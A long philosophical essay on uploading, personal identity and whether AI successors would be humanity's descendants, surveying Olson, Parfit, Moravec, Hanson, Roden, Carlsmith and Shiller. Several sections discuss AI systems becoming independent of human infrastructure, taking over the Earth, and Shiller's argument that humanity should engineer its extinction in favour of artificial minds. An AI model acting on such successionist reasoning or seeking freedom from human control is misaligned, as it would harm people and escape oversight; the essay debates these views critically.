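Eric Olson, one of the best-known defenders of animalism, thinks the debate about uploading starts from a mistake about what we are. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and since it has a healthy brain, it presumably thinks. If you were a mind distinct from that animal, two beings would be thinking your thoughts, and you couldn't know which one you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal.

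If human persons are animals, as animalists hold, then nobody can upload, because a scanner only collects information about an animal, which stays on the table, alive or dead. On the account Sauchelli uses, an organism lasts as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough. An animalist can therefore accept that a person survives getting an artificial hip, and perhaps that Dave survives his first few operations, but deny that the program left at the end is Dave. She does not have to say which neuron's replacement killed him, because the end of an organism's life may be a matter of degree.

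Animalism has uncomfortable results elsewhere. If surgeons move a woman's brain to another body, the person who wakes remembers her childhood and asks for her children. An animalist ordinarily has to say that this person is mistaken about who she is, since a brain is only one organ of the animal that used to contain it. If machines keep the woman's original body alive after all memory and experience have gone, the animalist has to say that it is still her.

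Some animalists go further and say that we are human organisms whether alive or dead. Sauchelli observes that a corpse may then still count as one of us. If humanity consisted of everything that counts as one of us in this sense, a planet with only well-preserved corpses would still have a human population, and that would not reassure anyone who worries about extinction.

The argument about the chair is stronger as an account of what we are than as a guide to what we should care about. A woman could agree that she is an animal, expect the animal to die, and still hope that something with her memories and affections will go on living with her husband. Parfit thought such a hope could be reasonable, and he based this view on cases of duplication.

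### One brain run as three copies

Suppose that Ruth lets a laboratory destroy her brain to scan it, and the laboratory starts three emulations from the scan. Each remembers Ruth's wedding and expects to go home to her husband. The first goes home, the second takes a job abroad, and the third spends the week arguing with the laboratory. By the end of the week, only the first has learned that Ruth's sister is ill.

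The theory that psychological continuity makes someone the same person seems to imply that each of the three is Ruth. If so, the first and the second are the same person, which cannot be true because only one of them knows about the sister. Nor can the first and the third be the same person, since the laboratory could delete the third while the first went on living. The lecture *What am I?* states the general rule that the logic of identity prevents one earlier person from being identical to two later ones.

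Nothing distinguishes the three on Tuesday morning, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is Ruth. If identity has to be strict, the remaining answer is that none of them is Ruth and she died in the scanner.

A defender of psychological continuity can adopt a closest-continuer theory, which adds the condition that a person survives only if no rival is equally continuous with her. None of the three emulations would then be Ruth, although a single emulation would have been. The condition restores consistency, but it makes survival depend on outside facts. Suppose the laboratory had started the first emulation on Tuesday and the others on Friday. Ruth would apparently have lived at home for three days and then died because a technician in another building started two programs. Chalmers notes that some people will find this dependence unacceptable.

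The case also challenges the argument from an unbroken stream of consciousness. The tiny robots could send each neuron's work to two computers instead of one. If both systems stayed conscious throughout, each would have an unbroken stream leading back to Dave, but they could not both be Dave. Continuity of consciousness therefore guarantees identity only if the stream never divides.

People without philosophical training may find duplication less of a problem. In a series of studies, Weaver and Turri found that participants consistently judged the same person to exist in two places at once. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports experiments in which a very minimal account of what survival requires best explained people's answers. These findings weaken the claim that common sense forbids duplication, but they do not remove the contradiction about Ruth's sister,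 so people who say that all three are Ruth probably mean something looser than strict identity.

Parfit thought the important relation was looser than identity. According to Chalmers, Parfit suggested in 1984 that when one person divides into two, the original is identical to neither but stands in a special relation, R, to both. R consists of psychological connections and continuity with the right kind of cause. Parfit's cases involved divided brains and teletransportation, a science-fiction procedure that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter, but the same reasoning applies to uploading.

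If Ruth had woken as a single emulation, she would have had everything she wanted from survival. Her link with that emulation is exactly the same when two others exist, so it would be odd if their existence turned a success into something as bad as death. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, Ruth should care whether someone continues her mental life, and all three emulations do.

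Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, similarly distinguishes types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Burning one copy destroys a token, but the novel survives in the rest. Walker thinks that both type identity and token identity matter to a person's survival, and that uploading preserves only the type. On this view, Ruth would lose something in the scanner, though much less than in a fire.

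Parfit's answer leaves the laboratory with practical problems. Ruth had one house and one husband, and if she had committed a crime, a court would have to decide whether to imprison all three emulations. Parfit's argument also helps people who already accept that the emulations are conscious, but it leaves open how much the relation matters if they are not.

### What philosophers and the public think

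The best evidence on professional opinion comes from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers ran in late 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers worldwide who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. One optional question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). A random sixth of the respondents had to consider it, and the others could choose to.

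About 1,000 philosophers answered. Of these, 551 (54.2%) accepted or leaned towards "death", 279 (27.5%) accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 187 (18.4%) gave some other answer.

The reasons for this result are less clear. In the same survey, 43.7% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19.1% a biological one, so the biological view alone is unlikely to explain it. Opinion on the teletransporter was closer, with 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. Some respondents apparently think that a person could survive in a new body but not in a computer, perhaps because they doubt that a computer can be conscious. In the survey, 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected this.

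The question also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or instant, and Chalmers himself would be more confident in his answer to one than to the other. It doesn't cover whether the emulation would be a human person either, so someone who answered "death" might mean that the computer would feel nothing, or that it would contain a conscious human being who was not the patient.

Studies of public opinion have mostly measured whether people think uploading is right, rather than whether they think it would work. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports a study of 1,040 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis kept 1,007 of them, after excluding careless responses and people whose native language was not English. Participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots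 replace his nerve cells one by one and copy their functions to a computer, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then rated the morality of his decision on nine items, each scored from 1 to 7.

The average rating was 4.58 among the 298 people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed in an afterlife. Believers were close to the midpoint of the scale, and no group was strongly hostile or enthusiastic. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved slightly less. The analysis was exploratory. About two thirds of those recruited were atheists or agnostics, so the averages are a poor guide to opinion in a more religious population.

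The study reveals little about whether people believe in survival by uploading, because the story states that the scientist wakes up. Its designers also avoided any scenario with two copies. Four earlier studies with 952 participants, reported by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, give a better hint. They found that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which would be surprising if those people had thought the scientist was killing himself.

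### Uploads as a new generation

If most philosophers are right that uploading is death, humanity could still continue after everyone had uploaded. Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive today, and humanity has continued because people had children. Ruth's emulations might be three new people who begin with her memories, much as a daughter begins with some of her mother's genes. They would resemble Ruth more closely than any daughter could, knowing the same songs and missing the same friends.

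If this is right, humanity could survive even if all its current members died. Eight billion people might upload in the mistaken belief that they would wake up in a computer. They would all die, and eight billion conscious emulations would take their places. Humanity would have continued, though this might be the worst event in its history. Someone who cared only about humanity's continuation could approve of the plan, even though the people being uploaded would have strong reason to refuse.

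The same gap appears in a consequence that Sauchelli draws from the psychological approach. If the continuity of memory is essential to our survival, an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories would be an existential risk. If everybody forgot their past one night but kept their language and skills, then on a strict memory theory nobody who went to bed would wake up. Yet there would still be people who could talk, grow food and bring up the children they found in their homes. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived.

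Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of individual people rather than as a social object that exists separately from them, although he allows for other approaches. Someone who sees humanity as more like a nation, which outlives all its citizens, will find it easier to accept new members who are not continuations of any earlier person.

The comparison with children has limits. A child has a human body, which is why Finneron-Burns would count the child and not the emulation. Parents also usually live to see their child grow up, whereas destructive uploading kills the person being uploaded, who is the emulation's only parent. This makes it a terrible way to have descendants, but a parent's death doesn't make a descendant less human, just as a baby whose mother dies in childbirth is still fully human.

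A harder problem is how closely a new mind must depend on a human brain. Chalmers discusses reconstructive uploading, in which a very advanced AI builds a person from surviving records, such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, letters and the testimony of friends. He asks whether a reconstruction of Einstein would be Einstein. For humanity to continue, it would be enough for the reconstruction to be a new human person.

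But some records are much more complete than others. A program built from a thousand hours of Ruth's conversation and detailed images of her brain seems close to an emulation. One built from a few of her letters would depend mostly on guesswork, or on what its builders knew about other people. As they added more people's writing and relied less on Ruth's, the program would become something like a software AI, with no clear point at which it became one.

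### Minds that nobody copied

Sauchelli sketches, without endorsing, a definition of "us" that covers *Homo sapiens* and any properly related biological organism. He calls the property these beings share H. The definition conflicts with the belief that people can survive as uploads. If everyone uploaded, nothing would have H, so humanity would be extinct by definition, but someone who holds that belief thinks everyone would still exist. For her, H is a property we have now but could lose and still exist, as a caterpillar can lose its legs. Sauchelli concludes that transhumanists who hold this belief, presumably including Bostrom, must give up either it or the definition.

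Some supporters of the psychological approach can keep something close to H. They think that we are minds, but that the laws of nature allow minds like ours only in living nervous systems. Their revised property, which Sauchelli calls H*, also covers beings with a nervous system of the required kind. If they are right about the laws, H* covers the right beings, even though being biological is only a condition for having the minds that matter.

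Animalists also have to revise their view if they want to include future species. According to Sauchelli's H-animalism, each of us is a living organism of *Homo sapiens* or a properly related species. Sauchelli wonders whether such an open-ended list, joined by "or", can describe the nature of anything. H-animalism still implies that people who replaced most of their bodies to survive in a ruined environment would be extinct. Sauchelli advises those who find this incredible to adopt a psychological approach instead.

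Defining us by our psychology may include more beings than supporters of this view expected. Suppose that we are minds that persist through our memories, plans, character and consciousness, and that functionalism is true, so none of this requires living tissue. A software AI might then have experiences of its own, remember them and carry out plans it made years earlier. None of its memories would come from a human being, but it would be the same kind of thing as we are. Sauchelli accepts that on such a view the AI could be one of us.

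If only such AIs remained, "we" would not necessarily have gone extinct. Sauchelli thinks that whether this outcome was a catastrophe would depend mainly on how it happened. The AIs might have tried and failed to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster, or a pandemic might have killed all *Homo sapiens* through no fault of the AIs. If the AIs had killed them, that could still be a catastrophe even though some of "us" survived.

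To exclude these AIs, a defender of the surviving-person test could require that a being continue some earlier human mind. But this would also exclude newborn babies, who do not continue anyone's mind. The defender could include them by also accepting minds that arise by birth or by copying from a human brain, but the test would then rest partly on descent, because it would depend on where a mind came from.

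Sauchelli himself doubts that any AI, at least of the current kind, is one of us, because he is not yet convinced that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that characterises us. The same doubt applies to emulations, so anyone who relies on it to exclude software AI from humanity must also be unsure whether Ruth's husband is talking to a conscious person.

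## The view that whatever our culture produces is our descendant

Some writers would count a software AI as our descendant even if it felt nothing and was not a continuation of any person's life. They think that people inherit language, skills and customs as well as DNA, and that whatever inherits our culture is as much our heir as a child is.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this idea famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observes that our distant ancestors passed on almost everything through their genes, whereas people now also rely on a growing stock of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Machines do a little more each year to maintain and extend that stock, and he predicts that they will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. Culture could then pass from one generation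 of machines to the next, leaving our DNA "out of a job".

Moravec calls this a genetic takeover. According to the online essay *Memetic Takeover*, the phrase was the title of a book by Cairns-Smith, who argued that several such takeovers had already happened on Earth.

Moravec describes the machines as family. He says they now need the attention a newborn needs and will grow into our "artificial progeny", although they will also usurp us. He also thinks ordinary reproduction is wasteful, because a bridge engineer's genes live on in her grandchildren but most of what she learned in forty years of work dies with her. A machine could inherit that knowledge. In 1995 remarks included in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he said that most of us would starve if we tried to reverse the evolution of technology. He wanted people to change themselves instead, and to build "robot children"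 suited to the new conditions.

### Hanson's argument for literal descent

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, thinks Moravec's talk of children is literally true. He argued for this in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and answered critics in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*.

He begins with the general theory of natural selection, which he says covers far more than DNA. If things tend to cause similar things to exist later, and the later things have the same tendency, they will spread wherever they can. The later things are the descendants of the earlier ones. A thing can have descendants by lasting, since its future self resembles it, by making its neighbours more like itself, or, most importantly, by creating new things. On this definition, an abbot who never fathers a child has descendants if he trains novices who go on to train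 others.

Hanson then claims that culture has long driven human evolution, for at least ten thousand years according to the Quillette article and many hundreds of thousands according to the blog post. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, and thinks that most human genes in this sense are now cultural. The researchers Waring and Wood make a more cautious claim, in a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. They argue that culture is overtaking genetics because it solves problems much faster, and that our species is still in the middle of the change. Roden's example of dairy farming fits their version better than Hanson's, because culture drove the change but part of the result was still in DNA. The invention of dairy farming, around 10,000 BC, favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults.

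Companies give AIs human tendencies so that the AIs can work with people. Hanson lists laughter, friendship, law and inquiry among these tendencies. AIs that help design better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on, which makes the new AIs our descendants by Hanson's definition.

Finally, he says that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. Human-level AIs did not yet exist when he wrote, so he concluded that they were descendants and that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares holding AI back to forbidding emigration to space because the settlers' children might outnumber everyone on Earth and kill them. He says that before anyone has left, the future settlers are just some of Earth's descendants.

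This last step weakens as AIs become more capable. Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense for each side to promote its own interests. The same should hold once powerful AIs and people share a world. Most parents remain indulgent toward their children even though they share a world with them. But a grown son who tries to take his mother's farm is both her descendant and her rival, so Hanson's two habits conflict in her case.

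Hanson thinks some descendants deserve better treatment than others. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, he counts the pebbles as your descendants, but they share few features with you and soon stop rolling. A novel is a descendant too, though it depends on people to reproduce far more than they depend on it. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might start a longer lineage. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria.

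The harm criterion makes his view less permissive than the word "indulge" suggests. An AI that killed everyone's children would fail it badly, however much human culture it had absorbed. So even someone who accepts his argument needs to know how a particular AI would behave before deciding to indulge it.

### Roden's test of independence

Roden also defines descent widely, but he does not think that everything descended from us is human. He calls members of *Homo sapiens* narrowly human. They belong to a larger network, the Wide Human, together with their tools, languages, cities and institutions. Anything that depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it is part of the Wide Human, including domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. Roden includes so much because people owe many of their abilities to the network. For example, to calculate with large numbers, we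 have to learn a system of numerals and methods such as long division, which earlier people devised.

His definition of wide descent is recursive, meaning that it applies to its own results. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and one of two things caused it:

1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both, or
2. another wide human descendant.

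The first clause covers the first generation, and the second adds all later ones. If engineers build an AI and it designs another AI, both are wide descendants, and so is anything the second AI makes. Unlike Hanson, Roden does not require descendants to resemble us in any way.

Under Roden's disconnection thesis, such a descendant has become posthuman when either technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human or it is a wide descendant of something that left in this way. To leave, it must "go feral" by becoming able to function and replicate outside the human network. It does not have to be cleverer than us or lack any particular feeling. Roden avoids listing the essential properties of a human being because he thinks science does not need such lists to explain how species arise.

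In his example, people begin to share their thoughts through some rich medium other than language. Over generations they might lose the ability to speak, and even to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. They could then no longer take part in our society, and our unmodified descendants could not take part in theirs. They might gradually split off as a new species does. If some of them kept a limited ability to talk to us, the separation would be only partial.

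### Four successors under Hanson's and Roden's accounts

The edited child from the clinic is close to Hanson's ideal because she inherits both DNA and culture and needs years of support. She is also human in Roden's wide sense as long as she lives on food from other people's farms and does some useful work. Her remote descendants could still be human in this sense even if they were posthuman by Agar's reproductive test.

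Suppose one of Ruth's emulations keeps a company's accounts in exchange for space on its computers. The emulation inherits far more of Ruth's habits than a daughter would, so she does very well on Hanson's first criterion. In Roden's view, she is human because she relies on the company's machines and does work in return.

A language model also inherits a great deal from us but, like Hanson's novel, it needs people to reproduce it. Roden wrote in 2013 that the AI systems of the time could not go wild, because people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts had to power them. Today's language models still depend on people for chips and electricity, and would even if they wrote all their own code. They are therefore part of the Wide Human, though that category also includes simple artefacts such as toothbrushes.

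If an AI mined its own metal, made its own chips and repaired its own power stations, Moravec would say that the takeover was complete. Hanson would rate the AI highly for its ability to spread, but it would no longer need our support, and its treatment of everyone else might disqualify it. Roden would call it a descendant of humanity that had ceased to be human.

In Roden's account, uploads stop being human when they become independent enough, so membership depends partly on power. The company can switch off Ruth's emulation if she misses the rent, and this weakness is part of what keeps her human. If she and her friends acquired their own mines and power stations and could live without anyone's permission, they would be posthuman, even if they remembered the same weddings and loved the same people as before. A forecast that no *human* upload will ever be fully independent would therefore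 be true by definition, and would not help predict how well uploads will do.

An AI could have either independence or power without the other, however. A colony of AIs around a distant star might need nothing from Earth and have no influence there. An AI that ran every bank and ministry would be powerful, but it would still belong to the Wide Human if it needed human electricians. Roden's requirement to contribute also suggests that if machines supported everyone and people did nothing in return, people would still be narrowly human but no longer widely human.

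The disconnection thesis treats posthuman status as inherited, so it could count even biological humans as posthuman. Suppose everyone died and a self-sustaining AI later raised children from frozen embryos. The children would have ordinary human bodies and might learn to read from our books, but they would be posthuman because they would be wide descendants of a posthuman AI. Roden could point out that they would still be members of *Homo sapiens*, which is probably what most people would care about.

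Roden also argues that we cannot judge what posthuman lives are worth until some posthumans exist. Since our technology may produce them, he concludes that we have an interest in understanding them, and therefore in making or becoming them. He answers the objection that this is reckless by saying that a sensible precautionary rule requires evidence of possible harm, which will not be available until a separation is close. But the same uncertainty is a reason for delay, because people could not easily undo a separation that went badly. We may also be able to learn about posthuman lives without putting many people at risk.

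### Unfinished projects as an inheritance

People leave their heirs unfinished work as well as habits and tools. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the idea that extinction would be bad partly because it would interrupt important projects already under way. Many good things, such as friendship, can continue indefinitely without ever being complete, and Knutzen calls their value perpetuation-value. Science, by contrast, has a goal, which he describes as the systematic comprehension of nature. He calls the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal progress-value. He assumes that art has no such goal, and Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

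Knutzen argues that progress matters apart from any happiness it brings. If people a thousand years from now discovered a single theory of all the physical forces and it made them no happier, he would still find the discovery meaningful. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which only the last runner crosses the finish line but the whole team wins.

He writes that "some future human beings" would carry the baton, and does not discuss whether other beings could. But he also says that it does not depend on particular people, so a physicist from the clinic could clearly carry it. It seems that an emulation could too, if it is conscious. For example, a dying astronomer's upload might resume the same observations the next week.

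Whether a software AI counts as a participant in the project depends on what completing the project requires. If the goal is to comprehend nature, a machine that printed the right theory without understanding it would not have reached the goal until somebody read the printout. Knutzen considers a related worry about people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and it does the participants no good. He agrees that making the chain would be pointless, but he thinks science is different because people find meaning in taking part and can identify with its aims. But if unconscious machines finished physics on an empty planet, their work would be much like the chain of lights. A conscious AI that was curious about the answer would have a much better claim to count as a participant.

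An heir to our projects needs certain abilities and interests, and its origin matters less. For example, an alien physicist who found our journals could carry on the work, and Hanson's definition is broad enough to count her as our descendant for doing so.

Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, argues that AIs would have reason to value our continued flourishing, because human culture builds up knowledge over time with the help of people who think differently from one another. This is encouraging, although AIs might get the same benefit by building other AIs that disagreed with them.

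Progress-value also runs out when a project is finished. If an AI completed physics in 2060, the need to finish physics would no longer be a reason to keep humanity going. Knutzen accepts this because he offers unfinished business as only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad.

### Whether descent is a reason to care

Hanson could be right about the meaning of "descendant" without giving anyone a reason to care about AIs. Several readers made this point in comments under *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* One says that instinct and tradition have led people to care about their biological descendants, but not about AI. Calling both "descendants" does not make people care about AI, especially if it might replace their biological descendants. Another says that people rarely value descendants as such, but love particular people and feel attached to humanity because of what humans have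 in common.

The appeal to evolution does not supply the missing reason. Selection helps explain why parents indulge their children, but a couple who choose not to have children have made a mistake only if they wanted to leave descendants. Similarly, someone can agree that resisting AI would be bad for the spread of human culture and still prefer a smaller future with her grandchildren in it.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson conflates several kinds of inheritance. A human being carries many separate lineages, including DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, and each reproduces in its own way. AIs may inherit our ideas, but they will not inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to pass it on. A man who fears that AIs will displace his grandchildren is therefore favoring his genetic lineage over his cultural one,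 not mistaking who his descendants are. The post also describes falling birth rates as an existing conflict between these lineages, because time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas cannot be spent on raising children.

Hanson could reply that culture is the more important inheritance. A grandmother may love her grandson mostly for his jokes and his kindness, much of which he learned from other people. Hanson has also written that encoding our features in DNA was only ever temporary. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AIs inherit nothing important from us. But it does not settle whether the grandmother should side with AIs or with her grandson if both need the same land or electricity. Hanson's criterion about harming other descendants seems to favour the grandson.

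Most people would also contribute very little to these heirs. A small number of companies build the most capable AIs, largely from writing in a few widely spoken languages. A shepherd whose language has almost no written literature might have thousands of biological descendants a thousand years from now and leave no trace in any AI.

Hanson comes close to conceding this in a brief aside in the Quillette article, where he says that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. The shepherd could claim the same exception. Hanson's best answer is probably that laughter and friendship belong to everyone, so an AI that inherits them inherits something from the shepherd too. Knutzen gives a similar answer about science, which only privileged classes from a few cultures used to pursue but which is now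 open to everyone, at least in aspiration. He adds, however, that people gain a share in a joint achievement through *appropriate* participation. If a company trained an AI on a woman's old forum posts without asking her, she did contribute to the AI, but it would be odd to call it her child.

### Whether fear of AI is prejudice

Hanson suspects that much of the resistance to his view comes from a dislike of strangers. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he suggests that people "other" AIs, or treat them as aliens, partly because the idea of a metal mind repels them and partly because they fear change. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he says that many people who worry about AI simply want to be partial towards humans, and he compares this partiality to racism and sexism, a comparison Williams rejected.

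In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs the charge that people who worry about AI are favouring their own group. They fear future AIs much more than they fear future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the extra fear is only favouritism.

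Carlsmith replies that prominent worriers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, fear what AIs would do and do not object to minds made of silicon. They are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs. If a man likes murdering people, his neighbours are not bigots for wanting to keep him away from power. The charge of prejudice therefore depends on whether AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans.

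Hanson thinks AIs will be our descendants because companies will design them to fill roles that humans fill now, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI could learn to fit into an office without valuing what its colleagues value, and the law may not restrain AIs that control most of the weapons. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja worries that AIs might want only profit. Robin answers that people already want profit, and she replies that they want it for the sake of other things, such as being liked. An AI that wanted only profit would have inherited that desire from our culture without our reasons for it.

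Hanson also argues that people are too trusting of their human descendants. In a 2012 comment on a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he wrote that their concerns depended little on how artificial our descendants were. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that anyone who expects AIs to be far less aligned with us than human descendants must also expect those descendants to be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts changing much faster. He asks readers how sure they are of that. Values have changed enormously over the centuries without the young generally killing the old, so many readers will feel fairly sure. But culture changed more slowly in the past, and this record does not show that our descendants will share our other values.

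Carlsmith takes this point seriously, but he draws a conclusion from it that Hanson does not want. If human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence it *more*. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that produced them, even creatures who want to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood what had happened. Perhaps we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would be pleased that it ended. But Hanson holds that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If that is true, Aristotle might hear the whole story and still be horrified, and his example would be a poor reason to leave the future alone. Even so, Carlsmith is uncomfortable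 with trying to control the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to connect this with attempts to control the values of AIs.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay notes that Hanson also objects to treating AIs as a single group. Clever people could in principle join forces and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might likewise have too little in common to unite against humans. This would make a coordinated takeover less likely, though people could still gradually lose influence to competing AIs.

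In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports Hanson's prediction that artificial life will one day conquer the Earth, and that its rulers will probably be very unlike us. Hanania describes them as "deformed and misshapen descendants" rather than a completely alien force. On Hanson's definition, humanity's descendants could therefore still control the world after biological people had lost control of it.

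## The view that the successors' character matters and their ancestry does not

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends AIs by arguing that they are literally our descendants. Other people who would welcome AI successors think ancestry doesn't matter. They judge successors by whether they would be conscious, whether their lives would go well and what they would care about. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a being that does well on these measures grew in a womb, was built in a data centre or came from another star, and human ancestry doesn't make up for doing badly on them.

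Many arguments for successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, rely on this position. The position's supporters judge successors by different measures, which can give different results. For example, a contented torturer has a pleasant life but terrible values. A machine that nursed the sick but felt nothing would do much good without having a life that could go well or badly.

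### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The dispute became widely known through a quarrel between two friends, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relays a New York Times report, the two argued at Musk's 44th birthday celebration at a Napa Valley resort in 2015. Page accused Musk of preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that he was pro-human and liked humanity. The date is uncertain, since Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at his 2013 birthday party.

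Musk has since said that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk late into the night about AI safety, which he thought Page took too lightly. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that Page wanted to create a "digital god" as soon as possible, and that OpenAI exists because of these conversations. This is Musk's side of the quarrel, and it gives little idea of Page's reasons.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, as a racist does because of race. The charge fits Musk only if he cared about species itself. If he feared that the machines would feel nothing or would kill people, he was judging them by their character, as Page presumably wanted.

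Musk may have moved towards Page's position. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. But a bootloader stays on the machine after the main software has started, so the metaphor doesn't show what Musk thinks should happen to people.

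### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, develops the view into an argument for ending our species on purpose. The argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and philosophical insight.
2. We will be able to leave out most human defects with comparative ease.
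3. If a comparatively small sacrifice by us would make future lives far better, we should make it, even if different people would then come to exist.
4. Artificial creatures could get much more well-being than humans from the same land, energy and materials.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a low cost to the people then alive.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and spend the resources on them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, or raise artificial ones instead. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that people have a duty to do it or that anyone should stop a couple from having a baby.

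He assumes that artificial minds are possible, but sketches a defence in a footnote. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers can build something that acts as we do. We think other animals have experiences because their behaviour, and the processes that produce it, are similar to ours, and the same reasoning would apply to such a machine. The comparison is less useful for current language models, because a system trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any.

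The claim about defects rests on evolution, which favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive and fertile, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. We therefore age, want things we cannot have and treat outsiders cruelly. Shiller thinks a designer could leave these defects out. But he seems to imagine an engineer working from a list of desirable traits, and an AI that learns from human writing may learn the cruelty too.

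Shiller argues for the principle about future generations from a weaker one, that we should not make ourselves slightly richer by doing great harm to people in the future. Most of us accept this in the case of global warming. But a climate policy also affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who suffer on a hotter planet may owe their existence to the policy that warmed it, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. If the policy was still wrong, the reason must be that it led to a world with less well-being than another that was available. Shiller sees no good way to accept that reason while denying that we should choose a better world over an adequate one. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything. Benefits must therefore have some weight,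 though perhaps less than harms.

To people who would rather cure our defects than replace us, he replies that even a perfected human would need food and a good deal of space, and that building a good mind from scratch would probably be easier than repairing one that evolved. To those who say that humans make the world more varied, he replies that artificial creatures could vary far more, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He concedes more here than he seems to, since humanity would then not be extinct.

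The premise about what the last humans would lose is the weakest, although Shiller does not list it among the points he expects sceptics to resist. He argues that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children. But people want more than comfort. A woman may want grandchildren, or want the village where her family has always lived to go on after her, and a pleasant old age among kind machines would give her neither. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias like racism. Even if he is right about the species, her wish for grandchildren does not imply a low opinion of anyone else.

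Shiller could reply that the loss to existing people only has to be *comparatively* small. Suppose that each of ten billion people loses 10 units of well-being through replacement, and that ten billion artificial creatures then enjoy 1 unit a year more than humans would have. The gain makes up for the loss after ten years and keeps growing. But by this reasoning, almost any loss is comparatively small if the future is long enough, including the loss from killing everyone who refuses to cooperate. Shiller forbids such killing, but his principle doesn't explain why, so he needs a separate rule about what we may do to people who already exist.

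### Alexander's conditions and the alien fleet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers such a rule in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He is open to AI successors and describes two possible outcomes. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human ancestors fondly, and have their own art, politics and philosophy, while ordinary people stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, an unconscious AI kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between and lists the features that would make him more willing to accept it.

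He puts consciousness first because he thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but perhaps only a few kinds of information processing produce experience. He would also like the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but together they might be something like a hive rather than a population of separate individuals.

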